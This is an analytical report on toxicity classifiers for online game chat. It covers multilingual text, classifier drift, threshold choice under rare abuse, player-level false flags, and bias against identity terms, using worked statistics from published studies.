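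### Several languages in one line

Players on international servers often combine languages, which linguists call code-mixing. The invented line "kurwa uninstall noob", for example, starts with a Polish obscenity and continues in English. *Creating and Evaluating Code-Mixed Nepali-English and Telugu-English Datasets for Abusive Language Detection* (2025) notes that tools trained on English often perform poorly on such text and that labelled examples are scarce. Its own 7,000 examples are online comments, but one difficulty it identifies should also arise in game chat. People who write Nepali or Telugu in Latin letters spell the same word in different ways.

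In the World of Tanks data, Cyrillic letters appear in 7% of messages but in 23% of those labelled hate and harassment, according to Guragain and colleagues. A classifier that performs poorly on Russian will therefore miss more hate and harassment than its overall score suggests. Pulipaka lists toxic multilingual messages classified as non-toxic among the common errors of a fine-tuned Llama model.

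Guragain and colleagues tried to fix this with a list of foreign swear words that both of their classifiers had missed. Adding it raised macro F1 only from 0.622 to 0.626. The gain may be small because the system applies its rules only when the two classifiers disagree. Russian slurs that both classifiers label harmless are therefore never checked against the list. Checking every message against it would take little computation and catch those slurs, but could produce more false positives.

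### How quickly classifiers age

*HALTT* (2026), which presents a historical dictionary of hateful language, cites studies that consistently found that hate-speech classifiers performed much worse on text from a period distant from that of their training data. Most evidence of this kind comes from social media and news comments. Justen and colleagues used 256,173 reader comments sent to a German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020, together with the moderators' decisions.

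They trained one classifier on comments from before November 2019, and another on an equally large sample from the whole period. Both then classified comments from the last eight months that neither had seen. The classifier with only older data had an F1 score of 0.590, and the other 0.632. The gap widened over time:

| Test month | Older data only | Whole period |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 |
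| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 |

The pandemic caused the sudden drop in March. "Corona" appeared 3,019 times in March and April but was not in the older classifier's training data. But the older classifier's fall from 0.655 to 0.473 overstates the effect of age, because the other classifier's score also fell by 0.121. That may be partly because two thirds of the other classifier's training data was older too, and partly because the later comments were harder to classify. Only about a third of the older classifier's decline is clearly due to outdated training data.

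These classifiers counted common words and word pairs, so they could not use unfamiliar words. A transformer can break an unfamiliar word into familiar fragments, but its performance can still decline over time. Justen and colleagues cite an Italian Twitter study in which BERT's F1 score fell by 0.227 within six months, compared with 0.284 for an older kind of classifier.

A game update that adds a character or a map could affect chat similarly, though probably less than a pandemic affects news. Expressions that were once acceptable can also become offensive as language and social norms change, as *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2023) points out. Classifiers that use match statistics can become less accurate over time even if the chat stays the same. Blackburn and Kwak note that the popular strategies in League of Legends keep changing, which affects how much gold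 players earn and how much damage they deal.

Random test splits don't show how well a classifier handles later chat. If a developer shuffles a year of chat before dividing it, December's slang ends up in both the training and test sets. ToxBuster's published scores come from random splits of chat from a single year per game, so they measure how well it handles that year's chat, not how long it will stay accurate. Training on the first nine months and testing on the last three would be closer to real use.

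### Deciding when to retrain

The simplest schedule is a sliding window, in which developers retrain at regular intervals on recent chat and drop the oldest. Justen and colleagues saw performance drop substantially within four months, which suggests retraining at least that often for news comments. Games may need a different interval, and a major update is a good time to check whether the classifier still works. A strict window would discard rare examples, so a studio with only 60 examples of threats should keep the old ones, even if some of the slang is dated.

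*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that compares recent text with a reference sample and tracks the wording, the amount of identity-based abuse, the classifier's uncertainty, how much text it flags, and how much abuse it misses. If any measurement crosses its limit, the system retrains the classifier on selected recent examples. Of these, 60% are toxic texts that the classifier is likely to miss, including attacks on identity groups, 25% are harmless texts that it is likely to flag, and the rest are uncertain cases.

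On later news comments, this raised recall from 84.5% to 87.8%. On DynaHate, a collection of hate speech designed to be hard for classifiers, recall rose from 71.1% to 85.2%. The gain was therefore larger on a different dataset than on later comments, and neither test used game chat. The trigger could also be too sensitive. If each of its seven limits had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm per week, the system would retrain unnecessarily in about 30% of weeks.

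Another option is to keep the same model and update the examples it uses. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen suggest that a language model could retrieve recently moderated messages, so moderators could add a new insult without retraining the model. Their experiment retrieved examples from the existing Dota 2 dataset, so it did not test whether the method keeps up with new slang.

Measuring missed abuse requires fresh labels. If three annotators each spent five seconds on 1,000 random lines a month, they would need about four hours in total. If 5% of lines were toxic, the sample would contain about 50 toxic lines, and a measured recall of 70% could be wrong by about 13 points in either direction. A monthly sample of this size would be enough to notice a sharp drop in recall after an update, but the publisher would have to pool several months of labels to detect a slow decline.

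The annotators could also relabel a few hundred old lines without seeing the original labels. If many labels change, norms or definitions have probably shifted, and retraining on the old labels would preserve outdated judgements. If the labels stay the same but the classifier does worse on recent chat, new vocabulary is the more likely cause, so the publisher can keep its old labels and add recent examples.

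## Decision thresholds and the cost of false positives

A classifier gives each line of chat a score, and the publisher must choose the score above which the system acts. The right threshold depends on how rare abuse is in ordinary matches and on how much harm results from flagging harmless lines or missing abusive ones. Tests on labelled chat often misrepresent how rare abuse is and ignore these harms.

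### The same classifier on rarer abuse

Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic lines and 1% of acceptable ones. This is what it would do with a million lines at four base rates:

| Share of lines that are toxic | Toxic lines flagged | Toxic lines missed | Acceptable lines flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 256,000 | 64,000 | 6,800 | 97% |
| 5% | 40,000 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 81% |
| 2% | 16,000 | 4,000 | 9,800 | 62% |
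| 0.1% | 800 | 200 | 9,990 | 7% |

The classifier is equally good in every row. As abuse gets rarer, there are fewer toxic lines to catch, and the number of acceptable lines that could be flagged by mistake rises slightly.

The 32% is the toxic share in the Siege data, which Yang and colleagues drew largely from busy and reported matches. Ordinary chat is probably closer to the middle rows. About 5% of messages were toxic in the Dota 2 matches that Schurger-Foy and colleagues picked at random, and slurs appeared in 2% of the Counter-Strike 2 messages searched.

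The rate in voice chat may be lower still. Morrier, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Toxicity Detection in Competitive Online Video Games*, analysed 207 million records, one per player per match, from the first month of Modern Warfare III. Activision's voice-moderation software flagged something in only 0.037% of them. The software worked only in English at the time, and many of the players may not have spoken, so the rate of abuse among people who talk could be much higher.

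Real classifiers can also wrongly flag far more than 1% of acceptable messages. Schurger-Foy and colleagues' best classifier for Modern Warfare III caught 59% of toxic messages and flagged about 9% of acceptable ones, so only 38% of the messages it flagged were toxic.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, can be high even when many flags are wrong. In the 2% row it is 98.6%, although 38% of the flags are wrong, and a program that never flagged anything would reach 98%. According to the European Commission, the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to publish the accuracy and error rates of their automated moderation. The *Digital Services Act* report from Unity, the game-engine company, gives an accuracy of 93.1% for 856,035 automated decisions, including decisions that content broke no rule. About 59,000 decisions were therefore wrong, but readers cannot tell from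 the accuracy figure how many of them removed acceptable content.

Ubisoft's report under the same law (2025) defines "false positive rate" in two ways, as the share of all messages that are wrongly flagged and as the share of safe messages that are wrongly flagged. In the 2% row, these rates are 0.98% and 1%, respectively. Both are low, but neither measures how often a flag is wrong.

A publisher can measure precision by having people read a random sample of flagged lines. A sample of 400 lines gives a result accurate to within about five percentage points. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen propose reading the highest-scoring messages in unlabelled Minecraft and Discord chat, for example the top 100. This takes less work, but it checks the clearest cases and gives little information about lines just above the threshold, where mistakes are more common. They propose estimating recall from a sample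 of messages that people have confirmed as toxic. If 2% of lines are toxic, people would have to read about 5,000 randomly chosen lines to find 100 toxic ones.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability that a line is toxic. If the system flags the line, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p. If it lets the line through, it makes a mistake with probability p. Multiplying each probability by the cost of the mistake gives the expected cost of each choice, so flagging is cheaper when

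p × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false positive

which rearranges to

p > cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

Suppose a publisher decides that showing a toxic line does three times as much harm as hiding an acceptable one. The system should then hide any line whose chance of being toxic is above 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 25%. This includes a line with a 30% chance, even though that line is probably acceptable. If wrongly hiding a line did three times as much harm as showing a toxic one, the threshold would be 75%.

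Morrier and colleagues apply similar reasoning to choosing whose voice chat to monitor. They set the value of catching an offender at 1 and the cost of monitoring a player for one match at c, so monitoring is worthwhile when the probability of abuse exceeds c. At an abuse rate of 0.037%, monitoring everyone would be worthwhile only if catching one offender were worth more than about 2,700 times the cost of monitoring one player for one match.

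The costs also affect which classifier is best. Schurger-Foy and colleagues trained several on the same Dota 2 matches. Their published rates imply these errors for 1,000 messages, of which 50 are toxic:

| Classifier | Toxic messages missed | Acceptable messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Highest balanced accuracy (77%) | 15 | 162 |
| Highest precision (27%) | 26 | 67 |

The classifier with the best balanced accuracy misses 11 fewer toxic messages but wrongly flags 95 more acceptable ones. It is the better choice only if a miss is at least nine times as harmful as a false positive. It scores higher on balanced accuracy because, when 5% of messages are toxic, the measure gives one missed toxic message the same weight as 19 false positives. The researchers used balanced accuracy because it is convenient for comparing classifiers across games, but a publisher has no reason to adopt the same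 ratio.

*Safety-Flag* (2026), a comparison of language models as content moderators, found that the model with the lowest cost depended on the base rate of harmful content and the cost of missing it. Qwen2.5-32B had the lowest cost in most situations. The smaller OLMo-2-7B did when harmful content was rare, and Gemma-2-9B did only when harmful content was both common and costly to miss.

### When a score is a probability

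The cost rule needs a true probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. A classifier is calibrated if the share of toxic lines at each score equals that score, so about 800 of 1,000 lines scored 0.8 should be toxic. A classifier can rank lines perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for example if all its scores are twice as high as they should be.

Training on enriched data usually makes scores too high for ordinary chat. If the toxic lines in both places are similar, and likewise the acceptable ones, a publisher can correct the odds:

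corrected odds = odds from the score × (real odds of toxicity ÷ odds in the training data)

If 32% of the messages in the training data are toxic, the odds that a message is toxic are 32:68, or 0.47. In chat that is 2% toxic, the odds are 2:98, or 0.02, which is about 23 times lower. A classifier score of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 in the training data. Dividing by 23 gives odds of 0.39 in the chat, or a probability of 28%. The same adjustment lowers a score of 99% to 81%.

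Another method, temperature scaling, divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant chosen to fit labelled examples. In *Safety-Flag*, this reduced every model's calibration error without changing any labels, because scores stay on the same side of 50%. But with a constant of 2, a score of 95% becomes 81%, so a system with a threshold of 90% would stop flagging that line. A publisher therefore has to calibrate before setting the threshold.

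Scores can also be right on average but wrong for particular players. In Morrier and colleagues' data, players with teammates from their own party (people who had chosen to play together) had almost five times the odds of a voice flag as other players, after adjusting for seven other factors. Friends may be more abusive or may talk more. But if the software also mistakes friendly insults for abuse, a given score would indicate a lower chance of real abuse among friends than among strangers.

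### What strict thresholds catch

Yang and colleagues expect a live system to run at high precision, so that false positives do not swamp the moderators. They report how much of each category ToxBuster would still catch in Siege at three settings:

| Category | 90% precision | 99% precision | 99.9% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 66.6% | 42.0% | 6.1% |
| Hate and harassment | 14.2% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
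| Scams and advertising | 8.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Endangerment of minors | 7.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Other offensive text | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Insults and flaming | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Extremism | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Threats | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

At 90% precision, ToxBuster catches two thirds of the spam but only one in seven cases of hate and harassment and about one in 85 insults. Weighted by the number of lines in each category, these shares give an overall recall of 28%, or about 5% without spam. Spam accounts for roughly 88% of the correct flags, so the 90% precision mostly reflects how well ToxBuster recognises strings of random letters and repeated phrases.

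The error rate may differ greatly between spam flags and flags for other abuse. If the 90% is the share of all flags that are correct, then 1,000 flags would include about 790 correct flags for spam, 110 correct flags for other abuse, and 100 mistakes. If all the mistakes were among the flags for other abuse, only about half of those flags would be correct.

The exact recall figures are uncertain. They imply that ToxBuster would flag about 10% of all lines at the 90% setting, but Yang and colleagues report 5.4%. A test set also held only about 124 threats, so 0.3% of them would be less than one line. The figures may therefore be percentages of words rather than lines. Still, recall is so much higher for spam than for the other categories that the counting method probably doesn't explain the general pattern.

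The three precision levels also come from data that are 32% toxic. If ToxBuster caught the same share of toxic lines and wrongly flagged the same share of acceptable ones in ordinary chat, its precision would be lower:

| Precision on the Siege data | If 5% of lines are toxic | If 2% are toxic |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 28% |
| 99% | 92% | 81% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% |

A setting that seems to make one mistake in ten flags could therefore be wrong half the time or more. The strictest setting is much more reliable, but it is hard to verify because, by the same rough count, ToxBuster would flag fewer than 200 lines of a test set at that setting. If people check n flags and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. For 200 flags, that is 1.5%, 15 times the 0.1% error rate that 99.9% precision implies.

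One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each category, since missing a threat does more harm than missing spam. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) recommends adjusting these thresholds together. It suggests requiring automatic decisions to be at least as precise as those of human moderators, then catching as many violations as possible within that limit. Designers then don't have to estimate how much harm each mistake does. But precision is an average over all flags, so flags just above a threshold can be wrong much more often than average.

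A classifier can give a high hate speech score to a message that is abusive in some other way. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined the 0.5% of tweets that a classifier scored as most hateful. On average across languages, 38% of them were offensive but attacked no protected group. This confusion would matter little in a game that hides both insults and hate speech, but a game that punishes hate speech more severely would give many players the harsher penalty for an insult.

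### From lines to players

Even if a classifier wrongly flags only a small share of lines, it can wrongly flag a large share of players, because each player types many lines. Suppose it flags 1% of acceptable lines, and a player types 200 lines without abusing anyone. If the errors are independent, the player has a 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%, chance of at least one false flag. A publisher that warned players after a single flag would eventually warn almost every talkative player.

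Requiring several flags helps a great deal:

| Acceptable lines wrongly flagged | Chance of at least one flag in 200 lines | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 0.0002% |

If a million players each typed 200 harmless lines, a classifier with a 1% false positive rate would flag about 52,000 players five or more times, compared with about two players at a 0.1% rate.

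Cheat detection uses the same idea. *Shoot the Honey, Cloak the Player* (2026) describes decoys that expose aiming software. The system flags a player as a cheat only after several abnormal reactions to the decoys in one match. In the tests, thresholds of two to five reactions produced no false alarms. The calculation treats the reactions as independent because the decoys are in different places and players meet them at different times.

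Classification errors in chat are far from independent. If a classifier misclassifies an abbreviation that a player often uses, it will keep making the same mistake. It may also repeatedly misclassify messages that are written in a dialect or second language, or that name a group. ToxBuster also uses earlier lines as context, so one misinterpreted exchange can affect how it classifies several later lines.

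If all the false flags fall on a tenth of the players, and the system flags 10% of their acceptable lines, the average false positive rate is still 1%. Only about 10% of blameless players would then get any false flag in 200 lines, compared with 87% if errors were independent, but nearly all of them would get five or more. A five-flag rule would therefore punish twice as many innocent players as it would with independent errors. The publisher could reduce this risk by counting each distinct phrase once, or by requiring flags from different conversations.

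If the publisher never resets its count of flags, the count mainly identifies people who talk a lot. At an error rate of 1%, a player who types 1,000 acceptable lines has a 97% chance of five or more false flags. Five flags in one match are stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues found that players with more than three chat reports averaged five flags per match. They estimate that using that average as a limit would identify about 6.4% of the toxic players whom nobody had reported for chat.

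### Flagged players in Siege

Yang and colleagues also compared ToxBuster's flags with a week of player reports in Siege. Other players had reported 5.47% of all players for their chat. At the 90% setting, ToxBuster flagged 82.1% of these reported players, which the researchers take as a sign of high precision from the players' point of view. But 82.1% is the share of reported players that the system found, so it is a measure of recall. Their percentages give these numbers for every 10,000 players:

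| Setting | Flagged and reported for chat | Flagged but not reported for chat | Share of flagged players reported for chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 449 of 547 | 2,499 of 9,453 | 15% |
| 99% | 280 of 547 | 885 of 9,453 | 24% |
| 99.9% | 226 of 547 | 563 of 9,453 | 29% |

At the 90% setting, ToxBuster flagged 29% of players, and only about 15% of those had chat reports against them. Yang and colleagues think most of the rest were abusive but not reported for it. This is plausible, because most players do not report the abuse they see. At the time, Siege also allowed only one reason per report, so someone who insulted and sabotaged their team might have been reported only for the sabotage. About half of the flagged players had been reported for something, compared with about one in six unflagged players. But people who played more matches that week had more chances to type a flagged line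 and to annoy someone, which could explain part of this difference.

False alarms could also explain why ToxBuster flagged 26% of players without chat reports. Its 90% precision and 28% recall on the Siege data imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.4% of acceptable lines. If one flagged line was enough to flag a player, someone who typed 21 acceptable lines in the week would have had a 26% chance of a false flag, so false alarms alone could account for all of these flagged players.

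False positives are a less likely explanation at the strictest setting. Even if precision there were only 98.5%, each player would have had to type about 280 acceptable lines that week to produce so many false positives. Most of those players therefore probably typed something toxic by Ubisoft's definition, though it may often have been spam, which other players are less likely to report than an insult.

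Moderators could settle the question by reading the week's chat from about 400 randomly chosen players who were flagged but not reported. They should read it mixed with chat from unflagged and reported players, without knowing which group each player was in, and record spam separately from personal abuse. This would take much less time than reviewing every flagged player.

Ubisoft evidently applies a stricter rule in practice. Yang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, on average, the newer ToxBuster identifies 50 players per game per day whose behaviour deserves a sanction. That is about 350 a week. In a game with 100,000 weekly players, even the 99.9% setting from the earlier study would flag about 7,900.

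### Rereading the mistakes

A false positive is only a disagreement with a label, and the label may be wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore reread 100 lines that ToxBuster had flagged and annotators had labelled acceptable:

| What the researchers found | Lines |
|---|---|
| Sexual content unrelated to the game, which could border on harassment | 42 |
| Clearly harmless text | 25 |
| Mention of a racial group, with debatable toxicity | 21 |
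| Racial term that implied toxicity in context | 12 |

The published results for Siege imply that 55 of every 293 flagged lines were false positives, a precision of 81%. Only a quarter of those false positives were clearly harmless, and 12% seemed toxic in context. If only that 12% had the wrong label, precision would be 83%. If everything except the clearly harmless lines was toxic, it would be 95%. The definition of toxicity therefore affects precision about as much as a major improvement to the classifier would.

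The audit is biased, however, because the researchers reread only the flags that counted against ToxBuster, so corrections could only raise its precision. Some of the 238 flags that counted as correct may also have been wrong. The researchers also knew how the system had classified the lines. With a sample of 100 lines, the share of clearly harmless text could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%. A third of the lines mentioned race, which suggests that mistakes may cluster around the names of groups.

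Of the 100 missed toxic lines that were reread, 65 contained misspellings. A lower threshold would catch some of the misspelled insults, but it would also flag every acceptable line with a similar score. Better handling of spelling could catch them without adding those false positives.

### Hiding, reviewing and suspending

The same score can justify hiding a line without justifying a suspension, because a wrong suspension does far more harm. A publisher can also ask a moderator to decide, which costs time but should prevent some mistakes. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025), whose examples are medical, derives the cheapest policy with three options. The system does nothing if the expected cost of a miss is below the cost of a review, acts automatically if the expected cost of a false positive is below it, and otherwise passes the case to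 a person. With invented costs, and 1 as the cost of a review, the policy looks like this:

| | Hide one line | Suspend an account |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of acting wrongly | 1 | 200 |
| Cost of wrongly doing nothing | 3 | 10 |
| Threshold without moderators | 25% | 95% |
| Probabilities worth reviewing | none | 10% to 99.5% |

Reviewing a single line is never worthwhile here because the review counts as the same loss as hiding the line by mistake. For suspensions, the threshold for automatic action rises from 95% to 99.5% when moderators are available. These percentages are the probability that the player has committed a punishable offence, which is a stronger claim than that one line is toxic.

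The policy assumes that moderators are always right. If they wrongly confirmed 5% of innocent players as offenders, each innocent player sent to review would add an expected loss of 0.05 × 200 = 10. Review would then be worthwhile only when the probability of guilt exceeded about 55%, rather than 10%. If reviewers are overworked or biased, ignoring weak evidence can therefore be better than investigating it.

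Moderators may also lack the time to review every case in the band. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) recommends that reviewers with a fixed amount of time take the cases closest to 50%. This is best when both kinds of mistake do equal harm. With the harms given above for suspensions, a review prevents the most expected harm near 95%, so moderators should start there.

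Lowering the threshold for review brings diminishing returns. In *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian tweets, reviewers could find 60% of hateful posts by reading the 1% that a classifier ranked highest. Finding 76% would have required reading 10%. In a game with a million lines of chat a day, reviewers would have to read 100,000 lines instead of 10,000.

*Challenges in moderating disruptive player behavior in online competitive action games* (2024) covers one week of player reports in Call of Duty: Modern Warfare II, including reports of cheating and offensive names. Moderators reviewed 11% of Monday's reports and acted on 9.8% of those. On Sunday they reviewed 17% but acted on only 5.9% of those. About 1% of all reports led to action on both days, so the extra reviews apparently found few additional offenders. This would be expected if moderators had already dealt with the clearest cases.

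Large publishers tend to automate the milder actions. According to Epic Games' *DSA Transparency Report*, filters replaced more than 32.6 million Fortnite chat messages with emojis in a year, including messages that contained personal information. If 1% of these replacements were mistakes, the filters removed more than 326,000 acceptable messages, but in each case the player lost only one message. The company's machine-learning classifiers either reject other suspected violations automatically or pass them to moderators, who consider the context before applying sanctions.

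Ubisoft reports 15,031 automatic mutes for illegal or harmful speech in 2024. It also imposed 19,603 game bans for such speech, but only 206 of these were automatic. By contrast, it automated 38% of its bans for "non-consensual behaviour".

The harm from a wrong suspension is hard to estimate. *Online Moderation in Competitive Action Games* (Li, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2024) found that moderation in *Modern Warfare II* reduced disruptive behaviour by up to 70% but also reduced the number of matches that disruptive players played per day by up to 12%. If an innocent player reacted the same way, the publisher would lose those matches without preventing any abuse. Innocent players might react more strongly, and even those who win an appeal lose access to the game until then. The study included only players whose cases human moderators had reviewed, so it did not measure how innocent players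 react.

A publisher that wants to suspend accounts automatically should at least know how often it would be wrong. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of its suspensions are mistakes, it would have to check about 600 suspensions and find no mistakes.

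## False positives on identity terms

An identity term is a word that names a group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "black". Players use some of these words as insults, but also to talk about themselves. A classifier trained mostly on the insults may flag a player who types "I'm gay btw", even though the message isn't an insult.

### How a group's name becomes evidence of abuse

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 10,000 lines, and 100 of them contain the word "gay":

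| Training lines | Toxic | Acceptable | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "gay" | 85 | 15 | 85% |
| Without "gay" | 1,881 | 8,019 | 19% |

The odds that a line is toxic are 24 times as high if it contains "gay", so a simple classifier that treats each word as separate evidence would multiply the line's odds by 24. If the other words in "I'm gay btw" gave the line a 5% chance of being toxic, "gay" would raise it to 56%, and a system with a 50% threshold would flag the line. A transformer can learn that the surrounding words matter, but only if its training data includes enough harmless lines with the word.

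Real training data can be heavily skewed against identity terms. In the hate-speech dataset HateXplain, annotators had labelled 85% of the sentences containing neutral names for marginalised groups as hate speech (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025, *Lost in Moderation*). Annotation guidelines can worsen the skew. GameTox's guidelines, for example, listed "muslim" as an example of extremism.

Developers have known about the problem since at least 2018, when *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues) showed how imbalanced training data can cause it. Slides on Data Council's website give examples from Jigsaw, the Google unit that makes Perspective. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, and "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam" scored 0.46.

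Such errors barely change the overall false-positive rate in an ordinary test. Suppose a million acceptable lines include 1,000 in which players mention their own identity, and the classifier flags 850 of those and 1% of the rest. The overall false-positive rate is 1.08%, close to the 1% rate for the other lines, even though most players who mentioned their identity had a line flagged.

### Testing 46 terms in game chat

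Van Dorpe, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Identity Biases in Toxicity Detection*, tested ToxBuster and Perspective on invented lines modelled on game chat. They chose 46 terms in 12 categories, including religion, skin colour, sexual orientation and weight, and added occupations and objects for comparison. They left out words that are always slurs. To make the sentences realistic, they looked through thousands of real chat lines and consulted four members of Ubisoft's employee resource groups.

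A program inserted the terms into 22 templates, such as "i like [group]", "[group] are useless" and "you play like a [person]". Some lines combined two terms, as in "mexican artist". The paper gives the total as 16,008 lines, but its counts for the individual templates add up to 31,350.

Four employees labelled 1,363 of the lines. They judged whether each line targeted and harmed a person or group, without guessing at the sender's intent, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers gave confident answers more weight when merging the labels. They trained a random forest on the merged labels and used its predictions as labels for all the remaining lines.

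To measure how strongly a classifier responds to a word, Van Dorpe and colleagues calculated a reactivity score. It is the average change in the probability of a "toxic" verdict when the word is present and everything else in the line stays the same:

reactivity = 100 × average of [P(toxic | word present, rest of line) − P(toxic | word absent, rest of line)]

The score can range from −100 to 100, and zero means that the word makes no difference. The researchers estimated the probabilities with logistic regression, which gives each part of a line a weight and converts the sum into a probability. Here is an invented case with three templates:

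| Template | Without the word | With the word | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "i hate …" | 88% | 95% | 7 |
| "i like …" | 50% | 73% | 23 |
| "thoughts on …?" | 12% | 27% | 15 |

The word's reactivity is the mean difference, 15. Its weight is the same in all three templates, but it has little effect on "i hate …" because that line is already near 100%.

The human and predicted labels combined marked 51% of the lines as toxic. The paper reports that ToxBuster flagged 88% of the lines and Perspective flagged 14%. The 14% figure must be wrong, because Perspective's F1 score could then be at most 42%, and the paper reports 63%. The results for individual terms imply that Perspective flagged about 27% of the lines.

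| Term | Reactivity: reference labels | Reactivity: ToxBuster | Reactivity: Perspective | ToxBuster precision | ToxBuster recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3.9 | 13.0 | 16.1 | 59% | 100% |
| trans | 3.0 | 13.2 | 1.6 | 58% | 100% |
| black | 2.8 | 13.0 | 6.2 | 58% | 100% |
| asian | about 0 | 13.2 | 0 | 52% | 100% |
| muslim | about 0 | 12.1 | 1.0 | 54% | 98% |
| white | about 0 | 11.3 | 0 | 54% | 97% |
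| canadian | about 0 | 10.8 | 0 | 53% | 96% |
| christian | about 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 53% | 94% |
| musician | about 0 | −11.8 | 0 | 58% | 62% |

For most group names, ToxBuster's recall is 91% to 100% and its precision is 48% to 61%. Among lines containing these words, it flagged nearly all the toxic ones, but roughly half of its flags were wrong.

### How much of the result holds up

The low precision does not show a bias against particular groups. "White" and "canadian" have about the same precision as "muslim". A program that flagged every line would have a precision of 51% and an F1 score of 67.9%, slightly above ToxBuster's F1 score of 67.2%. The published totals imply that ToxBuster flagged 91% of the toxic lines and 85% of the acceptable ones, so it hardly distinguished between them on this test.

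The reactivity scores of the two systems are also hard to compare. "Asian", "trans" and "lesbian" all score exactly 13.21 with ToxBuster, probably because it flagged every line that contained them. If it also flagged about 87% of the other lines, no word could have scored much above 13. Perspective flagged far fewer lines, so words could score higher with it.

Many of the templates, such as "I hate …", "… are useless" and "i don't like …", become attacks on a group whichever name the program inserts. This is why half of the lines were toxic, and why the precision figures are a poor guide to precision in live chat. ToxBuster was also given no earlier chat as context, and a line counted as toxic if the model flagged even one word in it. The researchers set Perspective's threshold at 0.5, compared with 0.7 in their colleagues' earlier test. Other settings would have produced different totals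 for both systems.

The lines also seldom represent the players the study is meant to protect. Only "i like being …" and "i am … and i am offended by this" clearly concern the sender's own identity, and by the published counts they account for 60 of the 31,350 lines. The study therefore does not measure how often ToxBuster flags players who mention their own identity.

More than 90% of the reference labels were predictions from the random forest, which was right on 89% of test lines. If it was equally accurate elsewhere, about 110 of every 1,000 labels were wrong. That is too few to explain ToxBuster's errors, since it wrongly flagged about 414 of every 1,000 lines. Even if every wrong label had made a correct flag look like an error, more than 300 of those errors would remain.

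The comparison between words still holds. Adding "muslim" made a ToxBuster flag 12 points more likely and adding "musician" made one 12 points less likely, although neither word had much effect on the reference labels. Hostile templates cannot easily explain this difference, because both words appeared in nearly the same templates. The reference scores may be too close to zero, since a forest trained on so few lines could miss a word's small effect. Even so, the 24-point gap is good evidence that ToxBuster was oversensitive to the names of groups. The evidence that it treated marginalised groups worse is weaker, because "black" scored only 1.7 points above "white", and "muslim" 2.5 above "christian".

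ToxBuster also wrongly flagged lines about objects. Only 6% of its flags on lines with "gun" were correct. Van Dorpe and colleagues suspect that the word beside the object, such as "black" in "i like black guns", triggered many of these flags. In a shooter, that line is most likely about a weapon's colour. ToxBuster made similar mistakes on real chat, where a third of the wrongly flagged lines that its developers reread mentioned race.

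### Commercial tools and newer language models

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited five commercial moderation services in 2024 and found the same weakness. In one test, they gave each service 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people. Google's general text-moderation service, which is separate from Perspective, flagged 385 of the 400, so it flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones.

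Such a result could arise if the texts about one group happened to be harder to classify than those about another, so the researchers also swapped the group's name without changing the rest of the sentence. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with the name of the majority group. Terms for Latin American people often produced slightly lower scores than "white", so the error depends on the word and does not affect every minority equally.

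Recent language models seem to largely avoid this error in simple sentences. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four models from Chinese companies, including on sentences that were identical except for the group they named. One model at first appeared to flag 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. However, eight of its 13 mistakes involved reclaimed slurs, which the test contained for only some groups. On identical sentences, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points, with a margin of error that extended almost to zero.

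One of the four models still flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quoted hate speech to oppose it, although its explanations often described the words as a quotation. In a game, this mistake would affect a player who repeats a slur to tell teammates what an opponent has just typed.

### Dialect, slang and reclaimed slurs

Classifiers can treat a way of speaking as evidence of abuse, just as they can a group's name. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Research since 2019 has found that both Perspective and academic classifiers flag African-American English too often. Language models can have a related fault. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) added dialect features or an explicit statement of the speaker's ethnicity to texts, and some of the classifications made by four models flipped. The rate varied with the ethnicity,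 the kind of marker and the size of the model.

Slang causes similar errors. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang, contains only examples that its creators classified as harmless. One hate-speech classifier flagged 7.8% of them and another 31.2%. Some of the flagged examples contain a vulgar word for a woman that means "amazing" in this slang.

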